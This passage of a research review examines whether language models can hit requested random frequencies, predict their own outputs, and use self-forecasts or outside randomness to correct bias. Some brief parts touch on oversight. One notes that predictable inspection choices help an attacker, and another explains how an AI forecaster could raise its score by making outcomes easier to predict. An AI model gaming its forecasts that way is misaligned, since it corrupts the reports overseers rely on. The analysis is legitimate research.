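| 33% | 33% | 28% | 88% | 0% |
| 50% | 77% | 56% | 96% | 67% |
| 67% | 93% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 93% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Qwen's output rises gradually enough with the requested percentage that we can estimate which request would produce 50%. A straight line between the results for requests of 33% and 50% suggests a request of about 40% when the named letter comes first. When the named letter comes second, that request would produce only about 39%, and it would take a request of about 46% to produce 50%. These are rough estimates, because Foster did not test requests between 33% and 50% and each figure averages over several pairs of letters.

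Some frequencies are out of range. Qwen chose the named letter at least 10% of the time at every request, so none of these requests would produce 5%. When the named letter came second, Nemotron chose it at least 74% of the time, so it could not produce 50% either. Naming the other letter while keeping the order the same would put 50% in range, because Nemotron chose the named letter between 38% and 82% of the time when it came first. But this changes the instruction as well as the number, and the new instruction has its own map from requested to actual frequencies.

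### When the map jumps

Haiku's map goes from 0% to 100% with a single value in between, and this shape is common. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested eight models with 100 independent calls per request, and all eight switched abruptly at 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls when the prompt asked for 45%, and raising the temperature to 2 made almost no difference. At exactly 50%, its choice depended on the words in the prompt, and it strongly preferred "sun" to "moon". When the prompt asked for "sun" 49% of the time, it never chose "sun". The same happened with all 11 pairs of words.

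Suppose a model with this kind of map needs to give an answer 30% of the time and correctly predicts that a request for 30% will produce 0%. Requests for 40% and 49% also produce 0%, and a request for 51% produces nearly 100%. A request for exactly 50% may produce something in between, such as Haiku's 67%, but changing the requested number can't bring that value to 30%. Even with perfect knowledge of its map, the model could only conclude that no request will produce 30%.

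A very steep map would be nearly as hard to use as a broken one. Suppose a smooth S-shaped curve gives 1% at a request of 49% and 99% at a request of 51%. Producing 30% would then take a request of 49.82%, and producing 40% would take 49.91%. The model would need an estimate of its map accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The model could also mix its requests, aiming for 60% in three calls out of ten and for 40% in the rest. A step-shaped map would turn this into a frequency of about 30%. But choosing the 60% target with a probability of 30% is the same task the model could not do before. It could instead use an outside random number to choose, which is one of the remedies researchers have tested.

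The step also appears when the model has to work out the target itself, as it would when correcting its own error. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well. Of the earlier fragments, 1,000 had been assigned to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, so the model should choose A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out, then almost never chose A. When the researchers changed the counts, the rate of choosing A again jumped as the target passed 50%.

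With three or more options, the map turns one distribution into another, so checking the two ends of a range no longer shows whether a target can be reached. Yang and Zhang asked models for "0" half the time, "1" 40% of the time and "2" 10% of the time. The share of "0" ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A model that assumed it would always give the most likely option would therefore have been wrong in some cases.

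### Three kinds of knowledge

A model may have evidence that its answers are biased but no evidence of the direction. For instance, its training text may include reports that chatbots are bad at flipping coins. Those reports are a good reason to doubt the model's own flips, but they don't show whether it should produce more heads or fewer.

A model's forecast of its own output for the exact prompt gives the direction and size of its error, which is one point on the execution map. If the model also assumes that asking for less produces less, it can determine which way to adjust the request.

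To know how far to adjust its output, the model also has to know how that output responds to a changed instruction. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 7, its favourite number from 1 to 10, it switched to 3 in 71% of calls. When they ruled out G, its favourite letter, its new favourite was K, which it picked in only 16% of calls. Knowing exactly how often GPT-4o picks 7 or G would not have been enough to predict either result.

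Zeng and colleagues tested whether models can predict how editing a prompt will change their output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had written a short program five times, and two of the five programs used an explicit loop. The edited prompt asked for helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", after the words programmers use to write loops. Opus predicted that it would still avoid loops, but all five new programs had one.

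Models also have trouble locating the point at which their own answers switch. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on tasks such as using a person's age and education to predict whether they earned over $50,000. The researchers collected predictions for every combination of inputs, so they knew where each model switched, and then asked the models for the smallest change that would reverse a given prediction. On the income task, only 36% of the suggested changes reversed the prediction, because most were too small. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any of the three tasks. These were mostly fixed predictions made at a temperature of zero, and a switch at a requested probability of 50% is probably easier to guess. Finding the switch would still not be enough to produce a mixture of answers.

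*Would this change your answer?* found that training can improve predictions about edits, but its test is too coarse to show whether a model could correct a coin flip. The test counts an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. Correcting heads from 75% to 50% is a 25-point shift, which the test leaves out.

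### What a single call can observe

A single answer of "heads" is consistent with any frequency of heads above zero, so one independent call can't show whether the model is biased, let alone how large the bias is or how the model would respond to another request. The model would have to learn these things some other way, such as through training or self-simulation.

Even a log of past answers to the same prompt would show how often the model gives each answer for only one request. Measuring 11 different requests with 200 calls each would take 2,200 calls and give standard errors of up to 3.5 percentage points. Repeating this for 12 versions of the prompt, as many as Foster used, would take 26,400 calls.

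A model needs less self-knowledge if it can run a prompt and see the result. *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that anyone who wants to know the effect of an edit could run the edited prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets models do this by calling themselves, because they overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided under a different prompt.

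Once someone has measured the map, applying it is easier. Every call can receive the same map and calculate the same corrected request without communicating with the others.

The map may change with the prompt's wording, however. Xiao and colleagues compared four equivalent wordings, and the one that gave only the probability of a "1" was the worst for Llama-3.1 but the best for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-4.1-nano, giving only the probability of a "0" instead raised the average error from about 18 points to 30. Small changes also matter in tasks that don't involve random choices. In one example from *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

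Earlier answers in the same conversation can change the map completely. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one call, the first followed the usual step, but the second was nearly always "1" at a request of 49% and almost never "1" just above 50%, apparently to balance the first. A map measured on single answers would not predict the second answer. A correction also adds text to the prompt, so the map the model used to calculate it may no longer apply exactly.

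### The absent-minded driver

A model that can't produce its ideal frequency may still benefit from knowing which frequencies it can produce. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the original version of the driving problem, in which the forgetful driver faces two identical-looking exits instead of three junctions. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and passing both means spending the night at a motel (worth 1).

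A fixed plan can't get the driver home, since always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh random draw each time. The chance of leaving at the second exit is p(1 − p) and the chance of passing both is p², so the average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin does nearly as well, with 1.25.

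The two exits are like two independent calls with the same prompt. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar case, in which an organisation gives the same instructions to many agents. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) mentions copies of a single agent.

Now suppose that a model takes the driver's place and can produce only 0, 0.85 or 1 as its frequency of continuing. These values are hypothetical.

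| Frequency of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | about 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 (ideal, but unattainable) | about 1.33 |

Suppose also that a request for 2/3 makes the model continue every time, while a request for 1/2 makes it continue 85% of the time. A model that doesn't know this will request the ideal 2/3 and average a payoff of 1. A model that knows how its requests affect its behaviour will request 1/2 and average 1.23, even though neither 50% nor 85% is the ideal rate. Its gain over always continuing is about 70% of the gain from perfect randomisation.

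The model can benefit without knowing its map precisely. The payoff is above 1 whenever the frequency of continuing is between 1/3 and 1, so a forecast of 60% to 95% would be enough to justify the request. But if the real frequency were 20%, the payoff would be 0.68, and the model would have done better to continue every time.

In this problem, the attainable frequency closest to the ideal is always the best one because the payoff falls equally on both sides of 2/3, but that isn't true in general. In the version with three junctions and payoffs of 0, 10 and 1, the ideal frequency of continuing is about 0.74. If the only choices were 0.5 and 0.95, then 0.95 would be slightly closer, but its expected payoff is 1.31, compared with 1.38 for 0.5. The model therefore has to compare payoffs, not just distances from its intended distribution.

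These calculations assume that the driver chooses the frequency before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that a driver who reconsiders at an exit may want to change the plan. Under the 2/3 plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so there is a 60% chance that the exit where the driver is reconsidering is the first. Recalculating the best plan with that belief gives a frequency of 1/3, but using 1/3 at both exits would lower the average payoff from 4/3 to 1.

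Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict if the driver at an exit treats the choice at the other exit as fixed. If the probability of continuing at the other exit is fixed at 2/3, continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. A model that recalculated its request in every call could make the same mistake as the driver who switches to 1/3. Choosing one request in advance and using it in every call avoids this.

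## Attempts to correct the frequencies

Researchers have tried many ways to bring models' answers closer to the requested probabilities, from warning the model about bias to retraining it. The methods that worked best used a program outside the model to supply a random number or keep count of the answers, so the model did not need to predict its own frequencies.

### Warnings and reports of measured frequencies

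Jang and colleagues tested whether adding to the prompt would make GPT-4o sample better. They compared a plain request with seven altered versions, using the same five target distributions and 200 calls per target. The table gives the total variation distance (TV) between GPT-4o's samples and the target.

| Addition to the prompt | Mean of five targets | Fair coin | 70% A, 30% B |
|---|---|---|---|
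| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| The model's measured frequencies, addressed to "you" | 0.47 | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| The same frequencies, attributed to "the assistant" | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| An apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| A warning that names the bias | 0.52 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 | 0.485 | 0.300 |
| Four reasoning steps to apply silently | 0.43 | 0.110 | 0.300 |
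| A sampling algorithm to work through in writing | 0.48 | 0.435 | 0.300 |

The prompts with measured frequencies are the most relevant because they gave GPT-4o the information that a perfect self-forecast would contain. One began "Across 200 runs, you produced: digit 3: 94.5%", followed by a statement that this was far from the target and an instruction to produce the target distribution. The warning included no figures, but it mentioned mode collapse, the tendency to give one answer nearly every time, and included an instruction to counteract it.

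The measured frequencies helped only a little. For the fair coin, the more common side fell from about 97% of answers to about 80%, but results for the 70/30 target didn't improve. The figures may not have caused the gain on the coin, because the apology contained no measurements and worked slightly better. When the researchers attributed the same figures to "the assistant", GPT-4o gave the same side of the coin in every call.

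One problem is that all 200 calls received the same report. If the report shows that a model outputs A too often and the model switches to B, it will do so in every call, which replaces one bias with another. The report also changes the prompt, so its figures may no longer apply.

The warning seems to have caused this kind of overcorrection. One target gave five options probabilities of 40%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 40%. The warning raised the TV for this target from 0.60 to 0.78, so at least 78% of the answers must have been among the three middle options, which should have made up 20%. For another target, one option should have come up half the time, but after the warning it made up at most 40% of the answers.

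Silent reasoning had the best average, but about three quarters of its gain came from the coin flip, which landed on one side about 61% of the time. Silent reasoning did not improve results on the 70/30 target.

Under the written algorithm, GPT-4o had to name a random number between 0 and 1, then choose A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied this rule correctly in all 200 runs, but its numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A. With two of the five-way targets, it usually ignored the number it had just written.

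GPT-4o is an older model, and with most of these prompts it could not reason in writing. A newer model might make better use of a report on its frequencies, but it would still receive the same report in every call.

### Avoiding a predicted answer

A model might be able to act on a prediction of its own answer even if it can't state that prediction accurately. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a task called the Second Chance Game. The model answers a set of difficult questions about science or general facts. In a new context, it sees one of the questions again, with its earlier answer hidden. The prompt states that the earlier answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and choose a different answer.

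Models also change some answers just because the prompt is different. To measure this, Ackerman ran a neutral version that replaced the criticism with "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is the increase in changed answers over this baseline, divided by the largest possible increase. For example, if a model changes 10% of its answers in the neutral version and 46% in the game, its score is (46 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 40%.

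Newer and larger models generally scored higher, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also score above zero without predicting its answer, by guessing at random, choosing an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies using token probabilities, where models supplied them. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that matched none of the strategies on either set of multiple-choice questions.

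*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiment, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer, it moved to the option it had originally ranked second 73% of the time on factual questions and 44% of the time on science questions. A random choice among the other three options would give 33%. The difference suggests that GPT-4o was setting aside its first choice and taking the next best.

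Models were more likely to change an answer if they had originally been uncertain about it. Ackerman points out that one would expect the reverse from a person, who should find it easiest to predict the answers they are sure of. Perhaps the criticism weakens the leading answer only enough to overturn a narrow lead. If so, this ability would be least useful for the strongest biases, where one answer is far ahead of the rest.

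Even a perfect score in the game would not show that a model could produce specified frequencies. The model can succeed by following the same rule in every call, which is to find the likely answer and give any other. If a model's simulated coin flips came up heads 85% of the time, this rule would make it stop saying heads altogether. To reach 50%, it has to say heads in some calls and tails in others, although nothing in the prompt distinguishes one call from another.

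The size of the adjustment also matters much more for the coin than for the Second Chance Game, where any sufficiently large reduction works. Making the 85% coin fair requires closing its logit gap of 1.73 exactly. A reduction of 1 leaves heads at 67%, and a reduction of 3 lowers it to 22%.

### Access to actual answers

A model doesn't need to predict its earlier answers if they are in its prompt. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits one call at a time and listed all the previous digits in each prompt. The digits were close to uniform, whereas digits from independent calls had been strongly biased. The same method failed for numbers from a bell curve.

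The longer list in each new prompt may explain why this worked better than the frequency reports. Even a model with no randomness could produce every digit equally often by always choosing the one that had come up least, so equal frequencies don't show that the choices are unpredictable. Gemini tended to avoid digits it had given recently, and this effect lasted for up to ten calls. If it chose which server to inspect in this way, it might inspect all the servers equally often, but an attacker who saw one inspection would know that the same server was less likely to be next.

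When the prompt showed only the most recent digit, the bias was strong again. Gemini mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. Seeing one digit is enough for the model to avoid an immediate repeat, but not to tell which digits have appeared too rarely overall.

Gu and colleagues also asked for 1,024 values in a single reply. The models had trouble producing the right number of values, and some lists repeated the same pattern every ten entries. Across separate runs, the first values in the lists did not follow the target distribution. This makes sense, because the model has no earlier values to balance when it writes the first one.

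Listing earlier answers also means the calls are no longer independent. Each has to wait for the previous one, and something has to store the results and pass them on.

Another option is to let a model consult a copy of itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor studied yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They tested whether a model could give the answer it would have given without knowing the person's race and gender. They compared the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" with the gap when the prompt left those details out.

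For GPT-4.1, mentioning race and gender changed this gap by an average of 3.85. The change grew to 9.24 when the researchers asked the model to answer as if it didn't know these details. It was still 7.25 when they included a version of the case without the details and told the model to consider only that version. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B also did worse when asked to answer as if it didn't know them.

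Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its reply. When asked to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. In a separate test, they supplied the reply that a copy had given to a correctly edited prompt. Both models usually adopted that reply, and their answers were closer to the ones they gave without the information than they had been with any of the instructions alone.

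The models didn't always defer to the copy, even though its verdict was the right answer. In a second set of cases, where they had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

For random choices, one reply from a copy is a single draw. If the copy outputs heads 85% of the time and the model repeats the copy's reply, the model will also output heads 85% of the time. Estimating the rate to within a few percentage points would take hundreds of copies.

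A model can, however, get a fair coin flip from copies of itself without estimating anything, using a method based on one John von Neumann described in 1951. The model gets one flip from each of two copies. If the flips differ, it uses the first, and if they match, it discards both and repeats the process with two more copies. If each copy returns heads 85% of the time, heads followed by tails and tails followed by heads each have a probability of 0.85 × 0.15, so the result is even. This takes about eight calls on average. The method requires copies whose answers vary, so it would be impractical for a prompt to which the model almost always gives the same answer.

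### Random numbers from outside the model

The simplest remedy is to have the model describe the distribution and let a program sample from it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's descriptions were accurate enough for this to work well.

A program can also draw a random number and put it in the prompt. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt contains the number 0.639 and an instruction to choose randomly from seven colours. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, finds the part that contains 0.639, and answers "purple". Given a new number in each call, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters produced digits that passed a test for uniformity. Sampling from a bell curve required at least 8 billion. The models can therefore convert a supplied random number into a sample, but they lack a source of random numbers.

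Access to a programming tool doesn't always make a model's choices random. The Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested wrote code that called Python's random number function, but the choices were not random, apparently because the tool started from the same state each time. Telling the models to set the starting value from the clock worked for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out that step. Letting a model choose the starting value didn't help, because it favoured certain values.

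Another way to add outside randomness is to vary the prompt. For simulated survey answers, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description. This reduced the TV between simulated and real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. The method relies on the model's sensitivity to these changes, so the result depends on how the model happens to react to each version.

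Xiao and colleagues give the model a larger role. They adapted a standard statistical method called rejection sampling, in which a program proposes answers and the model decides which to keep. For a coin that should land heads 70% of the time, it works as follows:

1. A program flips a fair coin and puts the result in the prompt as a proposed answer.
2. The prompt describes the target and the fair coin, then asks the model to accept or reject the proposal.
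3. The model should accept every heads and 3/7 of the tails, or about 43%.
4. If the model rejects the proposal, the program flips again and makes a new call.

Out of 1,000 proposals, about 500 are heads, and the model keeps them all. Of the 500 tails, it keeps about 214. Heads then make up 500 of the 714 accepted answers, or 70%.

In general, the model should accept a proposal x with probability

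A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P is the target, Q is the distribution of the proposals, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so A is 1 for heads and 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7 for tails.

The method reduced the bias. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average error over 101 target probabilities and four wordings fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The error also fell for the three other models, in most cases by more than half.

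This is surprising, because accepting 43% of tails is itself a random choice with a set probability, and models make such choices badly. But in this example, the model only has to make that choice when the proposal is tails. If it accepts 60% of tails instead of 43%, it keeps 300 tails along with the 500 heads, so heads make up 62.5% of the answers instead of 70%. A 17-point error in the acceptance rate causes a 7.5-point error in the result.

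Much of the randomness comes from the program. If the target is a fair coin, the model should accept every proposal, so its answers repeat the program's flips. For other targets, whether the model accepts a proposal also depends on the random sampling of its own tokens. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the outside source of randomness and suggest replacing the random number generator with a fixed split, in which half of the prompts propose heads and half propose tails. Something outside the model would still have to assign the proposals, because a model in an independent call can't tell which half it is in.

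The wording of the prompt accounts for some of the improvement. When the researchers always proposed the same answer, which removed the program's randomness, Llama's average error was about 12 points, still much lower than when they asked for an answer directly. But the model often left M out of its calculation, and the error rose to about 18 points when the researchers told it to include M, so the benefit of the wording depended partly on this mistake. With random proposals, the same correction raised the error by only about one point.

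Rejection sampling would help less with models whose execution maps jump at 50%, if their decisions to accept follow the same pattern. In the example above, such a model would never accept tails, because 43% is below half, so it would say heads every time. It would do better with a target of 60% heads. It should then accept 67% of tails but would accept all of them, producing heads 50% of the time. Its error would be 10 points, compared with 40 without rejection sampling.

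### Training on groups of answers

Training can correct a model's probabilities directly, so that the model needs no help when it answers. Jang and colleagues had suggested rewarding groups of answers instead of single answers. Arabi and colleagues developed a way to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

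For each prompt, the model gives 64 separate answers. A single answer of "heads" is neither right nor wrong, so the reward depends on how common that answer is in the group:

Aᵢ = 2(q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the answer being scored, q(xᵢ) is its target probability, and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is its frequency among the other 63 answers. The reward is positive if the answer is too rare and negative if it is too common.

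Suppose the target is a fair coin and the group contains 54 heads and 10 tails. Each heads answer matches 53 of the other 63 answers, so its reward is 2(0.5 − 0.84) = −0.68. Each tails answer matches 9 of the other 63, so its reward is 2(0.5 − 0.14) = 0.71. Training therefore makes tails more likely on this prompt.

Giving all 64 answers the same score for how well the group matches the target would not work, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and identical scores would all become zero. The size of the reward matters too. Arabi and colleagues tried rewarding answers only according to whether they were too rare or too common, which worked for most targets but not for those with many unlikely outcomes. An answer with a target probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as too rare if none of the other 63 answers matches it, and as too common if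 even one does. The same is true of an answer with a target probability of 1 in 200, so the model can't learn the difference between them from rewards that are all the same size.

The researchers measured excess TV, which leaves out the error that even a perfect sampler would have. The table below gives medians, and its first two rows exclude one family of distributions with many unlikely outcomes.

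| Test targets | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% |
| Families not used in training | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% |

The model became much better at following new instructions of a familiar kind, such as a coin with a bias it had not trained on. It improved less on unfamiliar kinds of distribution, where most of the error remained. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high.

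The main run took about an hour on one graphics processor and barely changed the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following. Training the model directly on the target probabilities made it fit the training targets more closely, but lowered its general knowledge score by 10 percentage points and its instruction-following score by 23.

In another experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on opinion surveys and on draws of coloured balls from an urn. The training removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts of the same kinds. It removed 56% to 69% when the model had to infer the probabilities, for example from the balls in the urn.

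Only the training process has information about frequencies, because it compares the 64 answers. Each call has no access to the other answers or the rewards. Training changes the weights so that each call starts with better probabilities. The model can then sample more accurately without being able to report how often it gives any answer.

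## When a forecast changes the behaviour it describes

A forecast included in a model's prompt can change the answers it describes. Suppose a model says heads in 85% of calls, and a note stating this is then added to every prompt. If the note makes the model say heads less often, the note is no longer true. This doesn't necessarily mean that no model could use an accurate forecast of itself.

### When an accurate forecast exists

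Let F(c) be the actual distribution of the model's answers when forecast c is in its context, with the wording and settings held fixed. If there are only two possible answers, such as heads and tails, c and F(c) can be the forecast and actual frequencies of heads. The forecast is accurate only if F(c) = c, which makes c a fixed point of F. If the answers must also meet a target q, the forecast and the actual frequency must both equal q, which requires F(q) = q.

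Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one accurate forecast exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the probabilities of the answers. The theorem applies to any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself, and the set of all probability distributions over a fixed list of answers is such a region. For a coin flip, let F(c) be the actual probability of heads when the forecast probability is c. F(c) − c can't be negative at c = 0 or positive at c = 1, so if F is continuous, the difference must be zero for some c from 0 to 1, and that forecast is accurate.

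The theorem doesn't show how to find that forecast, and its conditions may not hold for a language model. For example, a model limited to whole percentages has 101 possible forecasts for a coin, and an accurate value may fall between two of them. A model also may not react similarly to "50%" and "51%".

If a model always acts against the forecast of its behaviour, no forecast can be accurate. Suppose a model always outputs heads when the forecast probability of heads is below 50%, and always outputs tails otherwise. A forecast of 49% produces 100% heads and a forecast of 50% produces none, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Anyone could make a model follow this rule by adding it to the prompt.

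An observer who sees the forecast can predict the contrarian's answer perfectly, since the contrarian doesn't behave at random. The difficulty arises only when the contrarian has to see the observer's prediction too. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes more generally that it will not always be possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't decide at random.

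### Public predictions in economics

Social scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. An election forecast can change how people vote, and a price forecast can change how much farmers plant. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's theorem to argue against the claim that such forecasts can never be both public and correct. Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani modelled a commodity market in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

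Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the argument as p = R(P), where P is the published prediction and p is the outcome. If R is continuous and bounded, some prediction P* satisfies R(P*) = P*. To find P*, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each level of belief gives a different P*. A correct public prediction could therefore exist without any forecaster finding it.

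Later work limited the result. Critics objected that Simon's proof uses continuous quantities, while the number of voters must be whole, a problem similar to that of whole percentages. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

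Whether a forecast comes true also depends on how people react to it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating among hermits and self-fulfilling among trackers.

A language model could treat a forecast of 85% heads as a fault to correct, as a hermit would, or as an instruction, as a tracker would. In the second case, F is the same as the model's execution map. If that map jumps from 0% to 100%, a forecast of "100% heads" would be self-fulfilling.

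### A coin that corrects itself

In this invented example, the target is 50% heads, but the model says heads 85% of the time when it has no forecast. When it receives a forecast, it subtracts the reported excess over 50% from its usual rate:

F(c) = 0.85 − (c − 0.5)

For forecasts below 35%, the formula gives more than 1, so F stays at 1 there. The table shows what happens with three forecasts.

| Forecast in the prompt | Actual frequency of heads | Accurate? | On target? |
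|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | No | No |
| 67.5% | 67.5% | Yes | No |
| 85% | 50% | No | Yes |

If the model is told 85%, it corrects itself fully to the 50% target, which makes the forecast false. If it is told 50%, it makes no correction and returns to 85%. The only accurate forecast is 67.5%, which leaves the model 17.5 points above the target. If the model can state only whole percentages, no forecast is accurate, since a forecast of 67% produces 68% and a forecast of 68% produces 67%.

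Updating the forecast after each batch of calls doesn't help. A forecast of 85% produces 50%, so the next forecast is 50%, which produces 85% again, and the cycle never ends. If the model subtracted only half of the reported excess, the updates would settle, but at 73%. In general, if it subtracts s times the excess, the accurate forecast is above the target by

0.35/(1 + s)

A stronger reaction brings the accurate forecast closer to 50%, but no finite value of s makes it exactly 50%. A forecast of 50% gives this model nothing to subtract, so F(0.5) is always its uncorrected rate. A 50% forecast therefore satisfies F(q) = q only if the model has no bias.

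The difficulty disappears if the forecast describes the model's *uncorrected* behaviour. "Without this note, you say heads 85% of the time" remains true even if the model uses it to reach 50%, because it describes only calls that don't contain the note. Similarly, a clock that runs five minutes fast still does so when someone subtracts five minutes to get the right time.

A model can therefore use an accurate self-forecast to correct an error without paradox. The forecast must give the true uncorrected rate, and the model's reaction must turn that rate into the target. In the example, this means F(0.85) = 0.5, and F(c) = c is irrelevant. The frequency reports given to GPT-4o met the first requirement because they described uncorrected runs, but GPT-4o's reaction to them did not produce the target rate.

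An experimenter has to specify which behaviour the forecast is about. "How often will you say heads?" is ambiguous if the model's context will include its own forecast when it answers. The basic experiment avoids this ambiguity because the prompts used to collect the answers don't include the forecast.

### Rewards for accurate forecasts

If a model's forecasts influence its final behaviour, training it to forecast that behaviour could also lead it to make the behaviour easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* examines AI forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the forecaster can also raise its score by making the outcome more predictable.

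In the coin example, suppose the penalty for each flip is the squared error, which is (1 − c)² for heads and c² for tails, where c is the forecast probability of heads. The accurate forecast of 67.5% has an expected penalty of 0.219. A forecast of about 62% produces 73% heads and has a lower expected penalty of 0.209. Although this forecast is 12 points off, it makes the flips more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it.

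Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study training that avoids this incentive. Each update ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the coin example, the update moves the forecast toward the frequency that the forecast has just produced. The forecast stops moving only at 67.5%, where it is accurate but the coin is still not fair.

### Training that moves the target

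A model's behaviour can also change when it learns to forecast itself, even if no forecast appears in its prompt. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift of this kind in their fine-tuned models. Blandfort and Pawar measured it in four models, each trained on records of its own behaviour.

The records came from yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, drawn from a set of evaluations that Anthropic generated with language models. For some questions, answering "yes" endorsed a behaviour, and for others answering "no" did. Blandfort and Pawar calculated how much more often each model endorsed the behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". If a model did so 80% of the time with "yes" and 60% with "no", the gap would be 20 points, which reflects a tendency to agree. They chose this gap because it differs between models much more than the overall rate of agreement does,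 so general knowledge of AI models helps little in predicting it.

Each training example contained several questions of one kind, followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct reply was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories they had left out of training.

Training made all four models better at predicting their own gaps, but it also changed the gaps, by about 27 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-72B, 5 for Gemma-4-31B and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model that had learned its old record perfectly would therefore describe behaviour it no longer had. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that this partly happened with Llama. The correlations in their appendix don't clearly support that conclusion, so the evidence is stronger for the change in behaviour.

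In a second version, the models learned to state how much their behaviour differed from a typical language model's. When the researchers measured behaviour again after this training, the correlation between the forecast and actual gaps had risen from 0.47 to 0.84 for Llama and from −0.12 to 0.58 for DeepSeek. The models had therefore learned something that still applied to their new behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Training a model on a record of its behaviour can change that behaviour, and the process has converged only when the trained model's record matches the one used for training. One could measure the trained model, train the original model again on the new record, and repeat until the record stops changing. They report only one round, so it is unknown whether further rounds would converge. Gemma came close to converging after that round, but Llama changed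 so much that a second round might have changed it a lot again.

Training can also make a model easier to predict by making its behaviour more like that of other models. On a test of demographic discrimination, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But the average behaviour of other models, which uses no information from Gemma, also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12. For Llama, the two increases were 0.22 and 0.13, so more than half of its apparent gain in self-knowledge could have come from becoming more typical.

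Training Llama to predict single answers, with a method like that of Binder and colleagues, had a different effect. Its accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its forecasts of rates from a description of the situation hardly improved, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19. A coin flip depends on a single prompt, so this kind of training seems the more promising of the two for predicting it, but the experimenter would have to measure the model's coin flips again after training.

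### Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

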